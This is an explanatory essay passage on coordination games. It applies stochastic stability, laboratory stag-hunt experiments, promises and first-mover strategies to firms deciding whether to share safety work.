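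Suppose each firm occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. Moving the population from universal withholding to universal sharing then takes mistakes by about 5/7 of the firms in the same period, while moving it back takes only about 2/7. With ten firms, that means eight mistakes to start sharing and three to end it. If each firm errs 5% of the time, eight or more err together about once in 620 million periods and three or more about once in 87, so sharing keeps breaking down and almost never restarts.

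As mistakes become rarer, the share of time that the population spends withholding approaches 100%. Economists call an outcome stochastically stable if its share of the time remains positive in this limit. Peyton Young reached a similar result in 1993. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports that his model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in any two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, where a player who switches alone does worse.

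The prediction depends on mistakes being about equally likely everywhere, which is hard to defend if mistakes represent experiments. Firms that are all sharing already earn the most they can and have little reason to experiment, while firms stuck at withholding might well experiment in the hope of something better. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, analyse a stag hunt with R=8, T=4, P=6 and S=0, where the critical belief is 3/5. They set the probability of a mistake at ε where the safe action is the best reply, and at ε^a where the cooperative action is. In a large population, cooperation becomes the long-run outcome if a exceeds 3/2.

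In the two-firm example, the power would have to exceed 5/2, the ratio of the two fractions. If firms err one time in ten when everyone withholds, they would have to err less than roughly one time in 300 when everyone shares. Reducing mistakes by a fixed proportion, such as half, would not change the limit. Bergin and Lipman also prove that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes can remain the long-run outcome when mistakes are added. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about when people err, and Bergin and Lipman argue that economists need a theory to support that assumption before relying on the prediction.

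### How long the long run is

Even if mistakes are equally likely everywhere, the population may take a very long time to reach the predicted outcome. The ten firms leave universal sharing after about 87 periods on average if they err 5% of the time, but after about 8,800 if they err 1% of the time. With a hundred firms and a 5% error rate, the wait is over 100 trillion periods. Arieli and Young find in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that the time can grow exponentially with population size when random shocks affect individuals separately. Ellison et al. (2016) point out that a long-run outcome matters only if a population of the relevant size reaches it in a reasonable time. The prediction that a large industry that already shares will withhold in the long run can therefore be correct but irrelevant in practice.

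The wait may be much shorter if firms respond only to a few neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the hundred firms stand in a ring and each looks only at the two beside it. A firm with one neighbour that shares and one that withholds faces even odds, so it withholds. Once two adjacent firms have withheld by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their neighbours join them in the next period. With a 5% error rate, such a pair appears somewhere in the ring within about five periods on average, and withholding then spreads around the whole ring in about fifty more. A cluster of sharers in a ring of withholders shrinks from both ends. Local contact can therefore lead firms to withhold within a human lifetime, even in a population where this would otherwise take longer than the age of the universe. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the ring. *Building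 Stable Conventions* notes that universal risk-dominant play is stochastically stable on any network, again if mistakes are equally likely everywhere.

Learning can also favour withholding even when players make no mistakes. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) models two players who gradually shift towards whichever action has been giving the higher payoff. Their starting probabilities of choosing each action determine where they end up. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, players in the paper's stag hunt reach the risk-dominant equilibrium about 74% of the time. The same method gives about 80% for the two-firm example. But real firms don't start from random probabilities, and an analyst who knows that both begin with a strong habit of sharing should expect them to keep it.

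### The case for the better equilibrium

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten still ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, and their position makes a good deal of sense. Both firms can see that mutual sharing pays them more, and neither would want to leave it. Mutual sharing is also a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out to people who cannot confer. A firm that withholds must think its rival will fail to follow the same simple reasoning that the firm itself has just followed.

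Payoff dominance identifies what the firms would choose together, but each firm has to choose alone. A firm should withhold if it is less than 5/7 (about 71%) confident that the other will not. Suppose firm A is 70% confident that B reasons from payoff dominance, and expects B to withhold otherwise. A should then withhold. B may notice that A could have such doubts, which gives B a reason to withhold as well.

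Payoff dominance also depends on payoff changes that cannot affect a best reply. Adding 5 to P and S reverses which equilibrium it selects, although a self-interested firm should ignore such a change. A defender can reply that people expect others to aim for the outcome everyone likes best, so changing which outcome that is can change play without changing anyone's incentives. Whether people think this way is a question for experiments. Reasoning about rationality won't settle it, and Harsanyi himself took both sides at different times.

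### Matching the argument to the case

The global-games argument fits players who choose once, have no history together, and know more about their own circumstances than they could learn from any published source. Two firms weighing the private costs of disclosure might be in that position. If most of what they know about each other's payoffs is public, the argument no longer rules out either equilibrium, and the analyst has to look at what each firm expects of the other and why. Payoff dominance is most plausible in this case, particularly if both firms have seen similar arrangements work and each knows that the other has.

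The learning argument suits large populations whose members interact repeatedly and adjust to what they see, such as thousands of small companies following an industry custom. It is most informative about populations whose members interact locally or are already withholding.

The long-run argument doesn't apply to a few firms that choose only once. It also fails for two firms that choose repeatedly. Each responds to a single rival, so one mistake is enough to upset either equilibrium, and the difference between the equilibria's thresholds, 5/7 and 2/7, no longer matters. If each firm makes its best reply to the other's last move, and mistakes are equally likely in every situation, the two spend a quarter of the time both sharing, a quarter both withholding, and half mismatched.

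## What people do in laboratory stag hunts

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs of a stag hunt, pay people according to the outcome and see how many cooperate. Silva collected 182 laboratory sessions from ten published experiments, choosing games in which holding back was risk-dominant. In the average session, 61% of subjects cooperated in the first round and 37% in the last. If firm A in the two-firm example expected B to act like a randomly chosen subject in the first round, A would withhold, because 61% is below its critical belief of 71%.

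### Eight earlier experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight experiments published between 1992 and 2012. The 970 subjects took part in 90 sessions, which used 18 sets of payoffs. They could not communicate, and they changed partners during the session. Holding back was risk-dominant under 14 of the 18 sets of payoffs, and cooperation was risk-dominant under only two.

By the eighth period, most subjects cooperated in both of the games where cooperation was risk-dominant. Where it was not risk-dominant, the share who cooperated in the eighth period ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

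Two of the experiments had critical beliefs close to the 71% of the two-firm example. In a 1992 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, the critical belief was 80%, and by Silva's figures cooperation fell from 57% to 3% over 22 periods. In a 2002 experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, the critical belief was 75%, and cooperation fell only from 68% to 48% over ten periods. A five-point difference in the critical belief seems too small to explain such different results, so details of the design probably matter too. Among games with a critical belief of 80%, Dal Bó and colleagues found more cooperation in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

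The critical belief still helped to predict behaviour after allowing for whether cooperation was risk-dominant. A critical belief ten percentage points lower went with about 18 points more cooperation in the eighth period, but there was no clear effect in the first. This is probably because newcomers have to guess how often others cooperate, while experienced players have seen how often they do and can tell whether cooperating will earn them more.

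Subjects also responded over twice as strongly to a change in R−T as to an equal change in P−S, when both are measured relative to R−P. That fits the formula, since R−T was smaller than P−S in most of these games.

### Sixteen games on one screen

Because most of the earlier games had critical beliefs between 67% and 80%, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Seventy Brown University students each played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 periods, with a new partner every period. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 points and mutual holding back 60, while T and S varied from game to game. At the end, the experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen game in one randomly chosen period, at 35 cents a point. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the first period and in the last, with the critical belief in brackets:

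| | S=40 | S=30 | S=20 | S=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T=85** | 60 → 50 (80) | 51 → 21 (86) | 39 → 11 (89) | 40 → 9 (91) |
| **T=65** | 73 → 84 (44) | 56 → 36 (55) | 47 → 20 (62) | 44 → 10 (67) |
| **T=45** | 84 → 96 (31) | 74 → 80 (40) | 59 → 40 (47) | 43 → 19 (53) |
| **T=25** | 84 → 97 (24) | 81 → 96 (32) | 73 → 91 (38) | 63 → 57 (43) |

Risk dominance was neither sufficient nor necessary for most students to cooperate. Cooperation is risk-dominant in the eight games with a critical belief below 50%, but in one of them, with T=45 and S=20, only 40% of students cooperated in the last period. With T=85 and S=40, the critical belief was 80%, yet students cooperated 58% of the time over the whole experiment.

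The learning models predict that cooperation will spread if the share of cooperators starts above the critical belief and decline if it starts below. Based on the first-period shares, this prediction is correct in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, cooperation fell when the models predicted a rise, so the students seem to have needed a somewhat higher starting share of cooperators than the formula implies.

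One reason may be that participants paid particular attention to what a lone cooperator loses (P−S). By the last period, a change in P−S had nearly twice the effect of an equal change in R−T, although the formula gives the two equal weight at the experiment's average payoffs. This would also explain the high rate of cooperation with T=85 and S=40, where a lone cooperator loses only 20 points, half as much as with T=45 and S=20.

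On this scale, the two-firm example has T=75 and S=22.5. In the four games with the closest payoffs, between 39% and 56% of students cooperated in the first period and between 11% and 36% in the last.

Those figures depend on whether students play one game or many. Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play the same game in every period, and they cooperated much more. With T=65 and S=20, cooperation fell to 20% among students who saw all 16 games but rose to a high level among those who played only that one, even though holding back was risk-dominant.

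The researchers first suspected that a screen of 16 games was harder to think about. They tested this by giving single games five actions instead of two, which made little difference. They found better evidence that the games affected each other. In the first period, students were more likely to cooperate in a game if neighboring games on the screen had lower critical beliefs. By the last period, this effect was no longer statistically significant.

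Groups sometimes behaved very differently even with the same payoffs and the same screen. With T=25 and S=10, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. To check whether attitudes to risk mattered, the researchers had another 70 students earn chances of winning $35 instead of money, a method meant to make people value a gamble at its average payoff. By the last period, these students' choices did not differ significantly from those of the students who earned money in any of the 16 games.

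### Gains that leave the critical belief unchanged

Changing P and S by the same amount leaves the critical belief unchanged, so a self-interested player with fixed beliefs about the other would ignore the change. Ryan Kendall's 2022 experiment tested two games that differ in this way, and Silva reports the results. In both games, R−T is 11 and P−S is 13, so the critical belief is 54%. But when both players cooperate, they get only 1 more than when both hold back in the first game, and 71 more in the second.

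In round 1, 64% of subjects cooperated in the first game and 81% in the second. By round 75, the rates were 50% and 88%. The round-1 comparison is more reliable because the subjects had not yet influenced each other. With about 64 people playing each game, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in round 1 only about 3% of the time. The later gap depends on only a few groups. In one of the four sessions of the first game, everyone cooperated by round 75, and in another almost no one did.

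Silva and Kendall agree that the usual measures of risk don't fully explain how people play, but they disagree about what else matters. Kendall points to the "behavioral" part of the payoffs, which is how much better off a player is, on average, when the other player cooperates. Silva points to R−P, the difference in payoff between the two equilibria. In his view, a large gap makes the better equilibrium stand out, so people can coordinate on it. On this account, even a self-interested player has a reason to respond to the gap, because a larger gap makes the other player more likely to cooperate.

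Kendall's two games don't distinguish between these explanations. The behavioral part equals [2(R−P) − (R−T) + (P−S)]/4, so when R−T and P−S stay fixed, it rises and falls with R−P. In these games it rises from 1 to 36 as R−P rises from 1 to 71. Silva tested both explanations on his larger collection of 33 games and 2,528 people. He found that the gap between the equilibria, R−P, helped to predict cooperation, but the behavioral part did not.

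He also proposes a measure, relative salience, which divides a score for the appeal of mutual cooperation by a score for the safety of holding back. A value above 1 favours cooperation. Kendall's games score 0.97 and 1.38, and the two-firm example scores 1.05. If P and S each rose by 3, the example's score would fall to 0.87 while its critical belief stayed at 5/7. In the collected experiments, average cooperation stayed above one half only in games scoring more than about 1.15, so the two-firm example falls short on this measure too.

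The measure predicts well when the score is far from 1 and poorly when it is close to 1. Silva compared the measure with several alternative formulas on the same data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of a new experiment would be. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes a contrary result from a 2003 study by Schmidt and colleagues. Players in that study responded to changes in risk dominance but not payoff dominance, though the study defined risk dominance in an unusual way.

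In all these games, the players themselves received the larger gain, so the results are not evidence that the 4 units each sharing firm provides to the public would make the firms more likely to share.

People also don't fully count gains to their own partner. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports this result from an experiment with 606 students at Purdue University. Each pair played three rounds together. In each round, each student first decided whether to spend 15 points on an investment. They then chose between a safe individual task, which paid 73, and a team task, which initially paid each student 87 if both chose it and 17 to a student who chose it alone. Each investment raised the team payoff for both students by between 2 and 20 points for the rest of the match. The experimenters varied this amount from match to match.

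Suppose a student can use 15 points to make an investment that adds 10 points to each partner's payoff in every remaining round in which the pair cooperates. Investing in the second round can bring the student 20 points over the two remaining rounds, which is more than the 15 used. Investing in the third round can bring the student only 10. The pair would still gain 20 in total, but a student who counts only personal gains will stop investing. When stopping was in the student's own interest, investment fell by 16 percentage points from one round to the next, compared with 7 percentage points in similar cases where it was not.

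Overall, students invested 65% of the time. If all pairs expected to cooperate on the team task, self-interested students would have invested about 60% of the time, while maximising the pair's total would have required about 83%. Students chose the team task 86% of the time, but only 43% of matches were fully efficient. They were mostly willing to trust a partner when they could gain from it, but less willing to give up points for the partner's benefit. A firm that shares in the tempting variant has to make that kind of sacrifice, giving up 1 to raise its partner's payoff by 9.

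The 86% is not a good estimate for the two-firm example. The critical belief started at 80%, but investments lowered it, for example to 62% after two investments of 10 points each. Students also stayed with their partner for three rounds and could take an investment as a sign that the partner meant to cooperate.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the critical belief unchanged but makes a wrong choice ten times as expensive. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck studied how much such costs matter in a 2001 experiment with 192 subjects, who played for 75 periods with randomly changing partners. The experiment used three games with a critical belief of 80%. R was 45 and S was 0 in each, but the other payoffs differed:

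| T | P | Loss from holding back when the other cooperates (R−T) | Loss from cooperating when the other holds back (P−S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

Devetag and Ortmann report that behaviour settled faster when a wrong choice cost subjects more, and that the size of this loss also affected their initial choices. Across the three games combined, cooperation fell from about 63% in the first period to 24% in the last. When a wrong choice costs little, people may keep cooperating for a while after it stops paying, which gives a group longer to recover.

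The games differed in the gap between the equilibria as well as in the size of the losses. Mutual cooperation paid 5 more than mutual holding back in the first game, 25 more in the second and 33 more in the third. Some of the effect may come from this larger gap, which Silva considers important.

### Minimum-effort games

A minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with more than two levels of cooperation and often more than two players, in which the result depends on whoever contributes least. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it.

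The groups quickly fell to the worst of the seven equilibria. By the last round, over three-quarters of the subjects were choosing 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a higher number, 96% ended up choosing 7. But after they restored the cost, choices fell sharply again, even in groups that had just coordinated successfully.

A player choosing only between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will. That means being at least 50% confident in a single partner, but about 95% confident in each of 14 others if they choose independently. The experiment also included pairs, who reached the highest number when they stayed together but had widely varying results when subjects changed partners at random.

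In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) examined whether cost matters when group size stays the same. They had 60 students at the University of Virginia choose efforts between 110 and 170 in pairs. Each student earned the lower of the pair's two efforts, minus a cost per unit of their own effort. The cost was 1/4 in half the sessions and 3/4 in the others. Any common effort was an equilibrium at both costs, so the set of equilibria gave no reason to expect different behaviour. But for a student choosing between a high and a low effort, the high effort has the better expected payoff only if the probability that the partner also chooses it exceeds the cost. The critical belief is therefore 25% in one version and 75% in the other.

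Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs. By the last three of ten periods, it had risen to 159 at the low cost and fallen to 126 at the high cost. In two further sessions of 20 periods, the averages stopped moving apart after about the seventh period. Goeree and Holt explain the results with a model in which people make random errors, but costly ones less often. The model predicts averages of 154 and 126, though they estimated the amount of error from the same sessions.

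A further test of the model used groups of three, with costs of 1/10 and 1/2. Effort rose at the lower cost and fell at the higher one, as the model predicted. At the lower cost, it exceeded the predicted average of 154 and stayed at the maximum of 170. The evidence is limited because there was only one session at each cost, but it shows that a group of three can cooperate fully without communicating if the cost is low enough.

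The theory behind their predictions favours high effort when the number of players times the cost is below 1. A player making the uniform guess would use the same condition, because that guess puts the chance that everyone else will cooperate at one divided by the number of players. In the 1990 experiment, the cost was half the gain from raising the minimum, so the product was about 7. As Goeree and Holt point out, those conditions were rather extreme, so the collapse of large groups under them does not show that large groups always fail.

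### Whether failure is the rule

Early experiments such as the 1990 one made coordination failure seem common. Devetag and Ortmann argue that it is likely to be "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it. They cite later experiments in which small changes led to much more cooperation, such as making the safe choice less attractive, keeping the same people together, giving them more rounds to experiment, or letting them talk beforehand.

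In a 2000 experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, groups of eight played 75 stag hunts with changing partners. R was 1 and S was 0 in every game, while T and P both equalled a number between 0 and 1 that changed each round. The critical belief equalled this number, so holding back was risk-dominant whenever that number was above one half. Surprisingly, 65% of choices in those games were cooperative in the first ten periods, and about 90% were in the last ten. The experimenters also kept changing the labels and positions of the two actions, so subjects could not simply repeat what they had done before.

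Devetag and Ortmann suggest that facing many different games made people look for a general principle, and "choose what is best for both" was available in every round. About half the games also had no conflict between safety and mutual benefit, so subjects often saw each other cooperate. They also knew they would keep meeting the same seven people. The Brown students faced many different games too, but they never met a partner twice, and their cooperation declined when the critical belief was high. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the repeated meetings may not fully explain the different results.

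These results show that coordination failure is often avoidable, but not that it is rare. Devetag and Ortmann concede that a survey like theirs can hardly settle how widespread it is. In 71% of the sessions Silva collected, at least half the subjects were holding back by the final round, and in 18%, at least 80% were cooperating. But he left out games where cooperation was risk-dominant, and experiments that allowed people to talk or kept partners together. Anonymous firms that had to decide without talking would resemble his subjects, while firms that know each other and can discuss their plans are closer to the cases Devetag and Ortmann have in mind.

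### From students to firms

Most of these subjects played for modest sums. The Brown students earned about $34 each for less than an hour. Larger stakes would make a firm think harder, but would not necessarily make it cooperate. In the experiment by Battalio and colleagues, behaviour settled sooner when a wrong choice lost subjects more, and most groups settled on holding back. A firm that is less than 71% confident that its rival will cooperate has more reason to hold back when more money is at stake.

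Subjects also knew every payoff exactly, so they never had to wonder whether the other player was secretly in the tempting variant. A firm may have good reason to wonder. But students usually faced strangers they knew nothing about, while firms often know their rivals' past conduct and can write contracts. These differences have opposing effects on cooperation, and experiments with anonymous students do not show which is stronger. Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers have rarely tried to match experimental payoffs to any real situation.

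Comparisons between games are therefore a better guide to how firms would behave than the cooperation rates themselves. Cooperation became less common as the critical belief rose, whether the sessions used one game or sixteen, and firms would plausibly respond in the same direction. A claim that 20% of firms would share because 20% of students cooperated in a similar game would be much harder to defend.

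An analyst should also use results from the right period. A single decision about sharing safety work is more like the first period, when payoffs predicted behaviour less well, than the fifteenth. The outcome also depends on both firms. If each had a 39% to 56% chance of sharing, as in the four games nearest to the two-firm example, and they chose independently, both would share 15% to 31% of the time.

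The outcome may also depend on who makes the decision. Gill and colleagues tested how well their students recognised emotions from photographs of eyes. Pairs whose average score was one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to reach the best joint result. A company's decision may involve several managers and lawyers, and a test of individual students cannot show how such a group would judge a rival's intentions.

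## Building confidence through talk, example and small steps

If the payoffs of the two-firm example are fixed, firm A shares only once it is 71% confident that B will. B can try to raise that confidence by promising to share, sharing first, or starting with something small. These methods don't require a contract or a refund, which would change the payoffs. But they can't make sharing A's best reply in the tempting variant, where A would withhold even if it were certain that B would share.

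### Why a promise may prove nothing

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts the listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate. Suppose B promises A that it will share. B wants A to share whatever B plans to do, because A's sharing raises B's payoff from 1 to 10 if B shares and from 6 to 8 if B withholds. B would therefore make the same promise either way, so if A was 60% confident that B would share before hearing it, A is still 60% confident afterwards and withholds. Harsanyi said that this argument helped persuade him to drop payoff dominance.

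The argument requires T to be greater than P. If T were 6, the same as P, B would get 6 by withholding whatever A did, so it would gain nothing by lying about its plan to withhold. If T were 5, B would lose by lying, because A would share if it believed B, and that would reduce B's payoff from 6 to 5.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call it self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to do as promised. In the two-firm example, B's promise is self-committing, because B gets 10 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it if A believes it, but it is not self-signalling. In the tempting variant, the promise is neither.

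Joseph Farrell discussed Aumann's argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. Farrell found it compelling if B decides what to do and then speaks, but much less clear if B speaks first and decides afterwards. If an undecided B expects A to believe its promise, B does best to keep it, and if A understands this, A has a reason to believe the promise. But theory also allows an outcome in which B expects A to ignore the promise and so has no reason to keep it, and A is right to ignore it.

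A promise can help even if some firms lie. Suppose A starts out 60% confident, and every firm that means to share promises to. A promise then raises A's confidence to at least 5/7 if no more than 60% of the firms that mean to withhold also promise to share. If A starts out only 30% confident, the limit is 17%. Talk therefore helps most when a firm is already close to sharing.

### What players did with promises

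Experimenters have tested promises in games where T equals P and in games where T is above P. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let one or both players announce an intention before playing a stag hunt with T equal to P. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 40 students in Manchester exchange messages before playing the same game, and another 40 before playing a game with T above P. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, concentrated on games with T above P and had one player in each pair send a handwritten message. In all three experiments, subjects changed partners every round and were free to break their word.

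| Experiment | R, T, P, S | Critical belief | Who sent messages | Both cooperated without messages | Both cooperated with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 80% | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 80% | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 80% | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000, 900, 700, 0 | 88% | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
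| Charness | 90, 80, 70, and 50, 10 or 0 | 67% to 88% | One player | 16% | 86% |

(The figures for Cooper and colleagues, which Charness reports, cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.)

The Manchester results seem to support Aumann. When both players promised to cooperate, both did so 93% of the time with T equal to P, but only 25% of the time with T above P. The second game also had a higher critical belief, which may explain part of the difference, although cooperation without messages was similarly low in both games.

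In the second game, talk raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated from 27% to 47%, because some players trusted promises that their partners broke. On these figures, average earnings fell slightly, from about 649 points a round to 638, when everyone could have earned 700 by playing safe. In the game with T equal to P, average earnings rose from 684 to 886.

Charness found the opposite. Although T was above P, 94% of the senders who promised to cooperate did so, and messages worked about equally well at all three critical beliefs. Respect for a written promise can't fully explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them did, and both players cooperated 2% of the time.

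He also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose their action before writing the message. Both players then cooperated only 38% of the time. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two remained mixed. On the most cautious statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. If firms react the same way, an announcement will persuade a rival more while the decision is visibly still open than after the board has voted in private.

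It isn't clear why the results in Manchester differed so much from those in Barcelona, where Charness ran his sessions. When he used the Manchester payoffs with one-way messages, both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. The Manchester students sent their messages by computer, and both players sent them at the same time, which may make a promise harder to interpret when T is above P. The two groups of students may also have had different expectations of other people. An analyst should therefore treat Aumann's objection as a warning that promises may fail, and check whether firms in the industry being studied keep them.

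Even an honest promise doesn't guarantee cooperation. Clark and colleagues ran a third game with T=700 and P=900, in which a player who meant to play safe had no reason to claim they would cooperate. But players announced cooperation only about half the time, and most pairs settled on the safe choice. Both players got 900 if they played safe and 1000 if they cooperated, so they had little to gain by proposing cooperation. Using the players' observed responses, the researchers calculated that announcing the safe choice was more profitable if the safe equilibrium paid more than about 850.

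Larger groups find it harder to reach the best outcome by talking. In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Blume and Ortmann in which groups of nine exchanged messages before each of eight rounds. Only one group in eight chose the highest effort throughout. In Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's own experiment, an outsider told everyone to choose the highest effort. This worked in groups that stayed together, if someone read the message aloud so all the members knew the others had heard it. It failed when the groups changed every round, unless the experimenters also paid a bonus. A trade association's recommendation might likewise work better among a few long-standing members than among firms that come and go.

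### Words against deeds

A firm can also look at what its rival did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared this kind of evidence with messages in a stag hunt with R=70, T=P=55 and S=10. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message, while in others, one player saw what the partner had done with someone else in the previous round.

| | No signal | Message | Last action seen |
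|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: players who cooperated | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperated | 22% | 40% | 40% |

The differences in stag-hunt cooperation were not statistically significant, since there were only three sessions of each kind. But messages significantly increased earnings and the share of pairs who made the same choice.

In the stag hunt, senders' messages matched their next action 89% of the time, and their past actions matched it 80% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 63% for messages and 72% for past actions. Duffy and Feltovich had expected this difference because only the stag hunt gave senders no reason to lie. The two-firm example is also a stag hunt, but because T is greater than P, a firm that plans to withhold has a reason to lie. Past actions may therefore be better evidence than messages in that example, although this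 experiment didn't test such a game.

Promises and observed cooperation are worth trusting when the share of players who then cooperate is above the critical belief. In the stag hunt, where the critical belief was 75%, both signals passed this test: 92% of the players who promised to cooperate did so, as did 87% of those whose partner had seen them cooperating. In Manchester, with T above P, players kept only 45% of their promises to cooperate, well below the 88% needed to make those promises worth trusting. In the two-firm example, talk is failing if fewer than 71% of the firms that promise to share do so.

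Nobody can make this calculation unless the firms can see whether a rival shared. Repeated promises without observable acts, whether private assurances or public pledges by AI companies, are therefore a bad sign in themselves. Promises are easy to make but take some effort to check. B could say what it will hand over and by when, so that A can tell whether it did.

A promise may also conflict with past behavior. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006), players saw both their partner's message and their partner's last action. Results were generally at least as good as with one signal when the two agreed, but about as poor as with no signal when they conflicted. Messages were more truthful when the next partner could find out about a lie. If B withheld last year and promises to share this year, B probably needs to do something visible before A has reason to believe the promise.

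### Sharing first, in public

Suppose A decides first whether to share its safety work, and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A shares, B gets 10 by sharing and 8 by withholding, so B shares. If A withholds, B gets 1 by sharing and 6 by withholding, so B withholds. A can work this out in advance, so it shares and gets 10 rather than 6. This reasoning is called backward induction because it starts from the last decision.

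In the tempting variant, if A shared first, B would withhold, because that would earn it 11 instead of 10. A would be left with 1, so A withholds as well and both firms get 6. Going first therefore works only if R is higher than T for the firm that follows.

A may not be sure that B will follow. If A expects B to withhold after seeing A withhold, withholding brings A 6 for certain, so A should share first if it is at least 5/9 (56%) confident that B will follow. That is less than the 71% A needs when the firms decide at the same time. Moving first also means that A doesn't have to guess what B believes about A. It only has to judge whether B would gain by following and whether B understands this.

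If A shares first and B doesn't follow, A loses 5. The firm that would lose least by sharing alone should usually go first. For example, if B's payoff from sharing alone were 5 instead of 1, B could go first with only 20% confidence that A would follow. Society as a whole still ends up slightly better off when A's first move fails, even though A is worse off.

Firm B has to be able to see what firm A does. The Barcelona senders who fixed their action first gained little from doing so because the receiver saw only their claim about it. A could also publish its least useful work and keep the rest, so B needs enough expertise to judge what it receives. If B takes the work and keeps postponing its own contribution, A should suspect that T is higher for B than A had assumed.

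Experiments on bank runs support the idea. Depositors face a kind of stag hunt, because all do best if everyone leaves their money in, but each wants to withdraw if the others will. Masiliūnas (2017), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, describes a 2014 experiment by Kiss and colleagues in which the first depositors withdrew less often if they knew a later depositor would see their choice. The second depositors also withdrew less often after seeing someone leave money in.

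If A fears that B is in the tempting variant, A may learn more from B's record with other firms than from B's assurances. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game, in which an investor hands money to an allocator who is tempted to keep it. Letting the investor see the allocator's previous decision increased cooperation substantially, but messages from the allocator had little effect.

### Starting with few firms or low stakes

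Large groups often fail at tasks that pairs manage. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that in a 2006 study, Roberto Weber started with small groups, usually pairs, and added people slowly. Some of the large groups formed this way cooperated fully.

The five-firm example, in which withholding always pays 6, suggests why. If all five have to share at once, each firm must be 86% confident in each of the others, assuming their choices are independent. In a pair, each firm needs only 56% confidence in its partner. If the payoffs are the same at every size and the pair comes to trust each other completely, each of them again needs only 56% confidence in a third firm when it joins. The third firm can also see that the first two already share.

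The method requires newcomers who know the group's history and a pace slow enough for trust to form before the next newcomer arrives. Its main drawback is delay. While only two firms share, the public receives 8 instead of the 20 it would get from five. If existing members start to hold back when a newcomer joins, the group is growing too fast.

Firms can also start with low stakes. Dividing every payoff by ten leaves the critical belief at 71%, but A then loses only 0.5 if it shares alone. Suppose A is 60% confident that B will share, and expects B to act the same way at full scale as in a small trial. Sharing in the trial lowers A's average payoff by 0.08. Afterwards, A can share if B did and withhold if it didn't, which raises A's average payoff at full scale from 7.2 to 8.4. A can't withhold during the trial and watch what B does, because B is using the trial to learn about A.

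Trials can mislead, though. In the tempting variant, B would give up only 0.1 by sharing in the trial, and could then get 11 instead of 6 at full scale by betraying the trust it had earned. A trial can also be too easy. In the 1990 minimum-effort experiment, groups that cooperated when effort was free stopped once it had a cost again. A useful trial therefore puts something at risk, and the firms raise the stakes in steps. If B shares only material it loses nothing by sharing and declines every larger step, the trial isn't working.

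### Escaping a bad precedent

Firms that have withheld for years have good reason to expect the withholding to continue. In a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, members of nine-person groups repeatedly chose numbers and earned most by staying close to their group's median. Devetag and Ortmann report that the first median became a strong precedent, and that groups had trouble moving away from it even when everyone would have earned more at another number.

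But a history of failure may partly reflect who is in the group. Cautious people are more likely to fail both at first and later, whatever they have experienced. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* separates the effect of precedent from the effect of who is playing by randomly assigning precedents to players in variants of the stag hunt. Precedent still mattered, but less than comparisons of groups with naturally different histories suggest. Differences in attitudes to risk explained some of the gap. An industry's poor record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that its firms are stuck. New managers or new entrants may change more than a fresh start among the same people would.

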